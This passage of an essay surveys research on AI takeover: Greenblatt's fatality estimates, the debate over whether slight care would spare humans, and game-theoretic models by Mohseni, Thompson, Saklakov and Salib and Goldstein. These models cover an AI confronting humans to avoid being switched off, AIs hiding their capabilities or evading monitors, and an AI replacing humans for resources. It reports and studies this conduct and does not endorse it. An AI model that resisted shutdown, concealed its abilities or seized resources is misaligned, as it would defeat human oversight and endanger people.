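Soares's argument about energy and materials also depends on scale. Christiano guesses that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thinks the main drawback of keeping Earth habitable would be a delay of perhaps a month while the AI built its industry more carefully. Distant galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so a month makes little difference to how much of the universe an AI can eventually use.

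In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reaches a similar figure. He expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Either delay would probably reduce the resources the AI eventually controls by well under a billionth.

Christiano points out that people collectively spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on things they care about only slightly, such as protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they don't really believe in. If AIs had even a faint preference about human survival, it could matter more to their decision than the resources they would gain by killing people.

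An AI could spare people's lives and still take their world. Preserving Earth would slow it down more than moving everyone into shelters, and shelters would slow it down more than keeping people only as digital copies. Greenblatt thinks digital copies might take only about a trillionth of an AI's resources. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people alive indoors. It would be lenient in not killing them, but it would have taken almost everything they had, leaving them in a position similar to that of Hume's powerless creatures.

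Greenblatt gives three circumstances in which an AI's slight care for people would not save most of them. An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month, though it would also have less reason to attempt a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal. Several AIs might be racing one another to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals. Or an AI might want people to survive but never get around to arranging it, as human organisations often neglect small tasks unrelated to their main work.

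### Three ways people could die

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that seriously violate their developers' intentions, seized nearly all power. The AIs might kill people to gain or keep power. People could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example if waste heat boiled the oceans. Or the AIs might actively want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that Greenblatt counts it as death.

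| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other estimate | If people become harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking or keeping power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average | Shrinks |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average | Little change |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die | Little change |

The figures in the first row assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Combining the three causes, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. All of these numbers assume that a takeover has happened, so they are not forecasts of the overall risk of AI killing people.

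The first cause is the one that should shrink as the threat from humans falls. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. An AI that had taken power but was not yet fully dominant might also kill people to keep them from retaking power. An AI that could take over easily would gain little from a massacre, and one that still needed human allies might be worse off for it.

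The most dangerous time may therefore come when AIs are strong enough to attempt a takeover but people can still threaten them. Barnett argues that AIs would be unlikely to start a pandemic in the near future, because people still control most of the physical world and the survivors would retaliate. If this is right, the threat of retaliation would deter the weakest AIs, while the strongest would have less reason to kill people who could not harm them. For AIs in between, people might be too dangerous to ignore but too weak to prevent an attack, like the moderately dangerous poor in the earlier example of repression.

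Greenblatt's figures can also be used to estimate how much being harmless could protect humans. If the first cause disappeared completely and the other two stayed the same and were independent, the chance of extinction would fall from about 25 to about 18 percent, and expected deaths would fall from about half of all people to roughly a third. Most of the danger would remain because an AI can destroy people's habitat whether or not they threaten it.

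An AI's fear of other AIs could still cause some of those remaining deaths. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs. Expanding a few days faster would hardly increase the total resources available to AIs, but it could give one AI a much larger share of them. People might die because an AI would not risk slowing down for them while a rival was catching up. Small countries that a great power occupies to keep a rival out are in a similar position.

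Soares doesn't expect long struggles of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. That AI would face no pressure from rivals, but everyone's survival would depend on what it cared about.

The numbers are rough, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, he first put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20 percent. Separating the three causes is more useful than any of the percentages because it shows which dangers people could reduce by posing less of a threat.

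### Whether slight care is enough

Greenblatt and Christiano both expect an AI that cares slightly about people to give up a small share of its resources for them. Critics object that such an AI might still give people nothing. If it could eventually reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, which it could use for something it wanted more.

A comment under Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The commenter suggests that it would spare people, because their lives would outweigh the value of the solar system and keeping them alive would take only a small fraction of what it could reach. But if sparing people delayed the AI enough to put one galaxy of 100 billion stars out of reach, it would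 lose 12,500 times the value it placed on their lives.

As with land in the earlier example, the result changes if the AI values each additional galaxy less as it gains more. Christiano's comparison with human spending applies best to an AI like this, and poorly to one that wants the billionth galaxy as much as the first.

Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however much one could do with that billionth. He thinks many people already have this kind of care. Even people who judge actions mainly by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His definition makes the argument consistent, but an AI might still have a weaker kind of care that would save nobody.

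Researchers disagree widely about how likely the stronger kind is. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, partly because he thinks aliens or other powerful agents might reward an AI for doing so. The commenter who imagined the AI with the stars puts it at 10 to 15 percent, and puts the chance of care that comes from the AI's training at only about 1 percent. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences, and says there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

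A UK AI Security Institute study offers some evidence about whether present-day models avoid harm when they recognise it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated an incident in which the model had attacked a stranger's software project during a cybersecurity test. They found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, although when asked separately, it often said that an attack would harm a real person.

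If an AI does care about people, it may care about something slightly different from what they want for themselves. Sparing them would take few of its resources, but it could just as easily act on a faint wish to change or replace them. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he does not count as survival. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature so much that little of the original was left.

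## Models of bargaining between humans and far stronger AI

Greenblatt and Christiano guessed that a little care would be enough to save people, and their critics guessed otherwise. Several mathematical models show what these guesses depend on. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that needing each other would not keep humans and AI on good terms as AI became more capable, unless the AI cared about people. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners.

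### Dividing one unit of resources

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials that either could use. Humans with a share *x* get a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI technology makes resources more productive. If it raises *s* to 10, humans need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before.

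The AI turns each unit of resources into *k* units of whatever it wants, where *k* is its capability. Its independence is the fraction of its output it could still produce if humans got too little to keep working. At an independence of 0.95, human help accounts for only 5 percent of its full output. The AI may also care about humans. Its care is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the human payoff. The rest of the weight goes on its own output.

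If bargaining fails, humans lose some fraction of what they had before AI, and they may be able to impose a cost on the AI. Their disagreement point can therefore be much worse than their life before AI. Suppose a breakdown would halve their old payoff to 0.316. If 4 percent of the resources is enough to keep people working, an AI that benefits from their help but holds all the bargaining power can offer them about that much, which is worth 0.316 to them. They gain nothing by refusing, so the agreement can be peaceful and still leave them with half of what they had before AI, much like the weakened tribe's bargain with the settlers.

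### How much leverage humans need

An AI with no care gives up resources only to keep human help or to avoid a costly conflict. Mohseni proves that it will accept an agreement that leaves humans better off than before AI only if

value of human help + cost humans can impose > share humans need.

The two terms on the left are fractions of the most the AI could produce, and the share is a fraction of all resources. The table uses invented values and a required share of 0.1.

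| Value of human help | Cost humans can impose | Total leverage | Can humans be as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no |

A fully independent AI gains nothing from human help, so humans' leverage depends on how much damage they can do. Here they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce, which becomes harder as the AI's potential output grows. Humans who could destroy 15 units of output have plenty of leverage over an AI that could produce 100 units, but hardly any over one that could produce 1,000.

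Humans may get a bad deal even with enough leverage. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values in which humans could impose no cost on the AI. An agreement good for both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans reached one in only 37 percent. In the other cases where such an agreement was possible, the AI's bargaining power left humans with too little.

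If AIs competed for human help, the human share would rise, though never above the full value of that help. If several human groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Dependence therefore protects people who control something scarce, such as the supply of computer chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. When the AI is 90 percent independent, this elite stays better off than before even if the AI's care is zero, while everyone else does so only if its care is at least about 0.96. The gap is partly due to Mohseni's assumption that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

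### How much care an independent AI needs

Once an AI neither needs humans nor fears them, only care can give it a reason to leave them enough. Giving them the share *x* reduces its output by *kx* and restores their old payoff, *b*. If *a* is the AI's care, it gains by doing this only when

*a* × *b* > (1 − *a*) × *kx*,

which means that *a* must be greater than *kx* / (*kx* + *b*).

With *x* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.632, the minimum rises quickly with capability:

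| Capability *k* | Output given up, *kx* | Minimum care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

These figures are lower bounds that hold however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would need more care, about 0.21 at *k* = 1 and 0.96 at *k* = 100. Resources help humans less as they get more of them, so an AI with care just above the minimum would stop giving before they had a full tenth. The rise in required care with *k* matters more than the exact numbers, which also depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff, so no one could look for a score of 0.94 in a real system.

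Caring AIs may also grow more slowly than less caring ones. Suppose caring AIs leave 10 percent of their resources to humans, and AIs grow in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 30 percent of uncaring AIs and take half of their resources, uncaring AIs lose 15 percent on average and grow more slowly than caring ones. If the uncaring AIs learn to hide and monitors catch only 10 percent, their average loss drops to 5 percent and they come to dominate the caring ones.

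### AIs with limited wants

The figures near 1 depend on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on it. An AI that wanted only to prove a fixed list of theorems would not fit the premise.

Without the premise, an independent AI still needs some care, but the amount no longer approaches 1. Mohseni looked separately at cases in which the AI was highly independent and had strong bargaining power, and humans would lose a great deal from conflict. The median care required was 0.984 if the AI's goals were insatiable and 0.511 if they were not.

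The minimum also stays low if humans need less as AI improves. Suppose human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. At *k* = 100, humans would need a thousandth of the resources instead of a tenth, so *kx* would stay at 0.1 and the minimum at 0.14. Greenblatt and Christiano expect people to need a tiny fraction of what an AI could reach, so they think slight care is enough. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far.

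Barnett argued that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who are easy to satisfy. Mohseni agrees if people want only to consume, but adds that they may also want to be able to correct the AI. Even an AI with limited goals would then have to care somewhat about people to accept correction. It would have to care more when oversight works better, because it gives up more of its own goals by submitting.

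Mohseni also concedes that an AI could leave humans alone if it could get what it wants without taking anything they have. The partnership would end because neither side would need the other, but humans would be no worse off than before AI. This exception does not cover an AI that merely prefers to avoid violence, because people can still lose land and energy to an AI that outbids them.

### Thompson's three conditions for catastrophe

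The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. His *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. Thompson argues that even this superintelligence will take everything only if it is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor escape to a rival AI.

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If humans can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes this protection is gone and looks for others.

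In the first extension, no government can punish the AI, but humans can move some of their zinc production to the territory of another AI. The local AI can steal everything now and collect less later, after people have left, or it can skim a smaller amount each year and keep them. With invented numbers, suppose stealing yields 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while skimming yields 6 every year. If *d* is the value of income a year from now relative to income today, skimming is better when

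6 / (1 − *d*) > 10 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*),

which is true whenever *d* is above one half. People must also have somewhere better to go. If the rival AIs all steal as much, or agree not to compete, moving does not help.

The second extension removes the rivals. An AI that humans cannot escape is like Olson's stationary bandit, so if it is patient, it taxes them instead of plundering them. The arithmetic is the same as before. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. Thompson therefore warns against trying to make AI safe by giving it a short time horizon, because an AI that ignores the future would have no reason to preserve its tax base.

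In the third extension, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no later taxes to protect. Humans respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it must either leave humans alone or pay them in advance to mine more. Thompson takes this idea from research on traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If buying zinc is worth 5 to the AI and looking elsewhere is worth 4, it will pay in advance if it values later delivery at least four-fifths as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it ignores the humans, who remain poor.

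### Whether humans still produce something the AI wants

To judge success, Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as before AI. A patient AI that taxed people heavily forever would avoid catastrophe in Thompson's sense but leave them much worse off than they are now. Thompson applies the second extension to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would feed and educate them if this increased their output.

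A deeper disagreement is over what people would still have to offer. In all three extensions, the AI wants something that people make. Thompson's AI can take their output, but it cannot remove them and use the land itself. Adding that option can reverse the result. Suppose the AI can either collect 6 a year in tax, or spend 20 to remove the humans and then get 8 a year from machines on the same land. The extra 2 a year would cover the cost of removal after ten years.

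| Value of next year's income relative to today's | Tax for ever | Steal now | Replace humans | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 20 | tax |
| 0.95 | 120 | 48 | 140 | replace |

An AI's patience protects people only while they bring in more than the AI could get from the same resources without them. Once they bring in less, a more patient AI is more dangerous to them.

Thompson answers part of this worry with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but its computing power may be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would do better to leave the mining to people. Human work could therefore add something, but it may not add more than people use up. If human help raises the AI's output by 5 percent of the maximum and people need a tenth of the resources,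 the AI loses by keeping them. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human jobs, makes an exception for a world in which the energy that feeds people could run more AI instead.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example by polluting, and Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less. But an AI that wants nothing humans have would not accept their payment, and one that wants only their land may find it easier to seize the land than to bargain for it. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for a period when AI is already very powerful but still relies on human work.

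### Fear of being switched off

In Thompson's extensions, the AI has nothing to fear from people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which an AI gains nothing from taking human property but may lose everything if people switch it off.

The AI earns 1 unit of reward each period it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down permanently with probability *p* each period. If it confronts them, it gives up the first period's reward and takes a one-time loss, but nobody can shut it down after that. Saklakov counts disabling the off-switch as confrontation, as well as using force. If *g* is the value of next period's reward relative to today's, cooperation is worth 1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*)), and confrontation is worth *g* / (1 − *g*) minus the one-time loss.

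At *g* = 0.99, the highest cost the AI would accept depends heavily on what it expects humans to do:

| Chance of shutdown each period | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which the AI confronts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | never confronts |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

As the fear view predicts, the AI has no reason to act against people who will never switch it off. But even a one percent risk of being switched off in each period would make it give up almost half of its expected future to remove the threat. Its incentive to fight is stronger still if it expects an attack soon.

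Saklakov then adds the human response to the model. If the AI would lose by confronting humans, they can trust it and peace is stable. If it would gain, or even break even, humans shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to cooperate. Human precautions can therefore increase the danger they are meant to prevent, as in the security dilemma.

A patient AI is gentler in Thompson's model because it protects people who provide it with income, but more dangerous in Saklakov's because it has more to lose if people switch it off. The short time horizon that Thompson warns against would make Saklakov's AI less likely to resist shutdown. Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds and that the AI earns no more afterwards than before, so the model isolates the effect of fear, much as the preemptive strike game does. It cannot show how an AI would treat harmless people whose land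 it wanted.

Humans might also stop an AI's development even if they did not expect it to attack. They are the side losing power in the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. In an example that Mohseni computed, humans could halt development and keep their current terms, or let the AI become more powerful and bargain again. If the AI had no care for humans, they halted development in 65 percent of the later situations, at a loss to both sides. With care of 0.8, they halted it in 86 percent, because the AI's care had improved their current terms and given them more to lose. With care of 0.998 or higher, they always let development continue.

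Mohseni adds that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a caring AI may do better by hiding its abilities. Humans could then infer little about an AI's intentions from its concealment, and testing could miss the systems they most wanted to find.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Legal rights for AIs might change these incentives. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, which treats an AI as property. The owner has good reason to shut down or retrain the AI if another version would serve the owner's goals better, and police and courts would side with the owner. The owner benefits from doing this, but everyone else shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

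Salib and Goldstein represent the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both prefer peace to war. The AI's payoffs are below, and the human payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3,000 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5,000 | 1,000 |

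In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI, an attack by humans can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI has reason to attack both out of fear and for gain. Compared with leaving humans alone, attacking gains it 1,000 if they would attack it and 2,000 if they would not. It would therefore still have reason to attack if humans were harmless. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including those of a Stag Hunt, in which trust might be enough to keep the peace. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

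They reject two legal remedies that seem obvious. Threatening to punish an AI for bad behaviour does little if the AI already expects humans to shut it down. Giving the AI a right not to be shut down also fails, because humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small deals, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. Each deal would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future deals. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could influence it.

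Trade must be worth more to each side than the gain from a surprise attack, which is 2,000 with the payoffs above. Suppose trade brings each side 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 97% of this year's. Trade is then worth about 3,333 in total, which raises the payoff from peace to about 6,333, above the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade brings only 50 a year, the payoff from peace is about 4,667, and attacking is again the better choice. Even at 100 a year, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

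Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but would risk a great deal by trying. They exclude AIs so strong that they may "simply not need anything from humans, nor face any risk" from destroying humanity. They think comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent AIs out of this excluded group for a long time.

Mohseni objects that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as an AI stops depending on people. Laws that still bound such an AI would protect people, but humans would no longer have the power to enforce them. Another AI could enforce the laws, in which case people would depend on how much that AI cared about them, or a constraint built into the first AI could make it obey, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.
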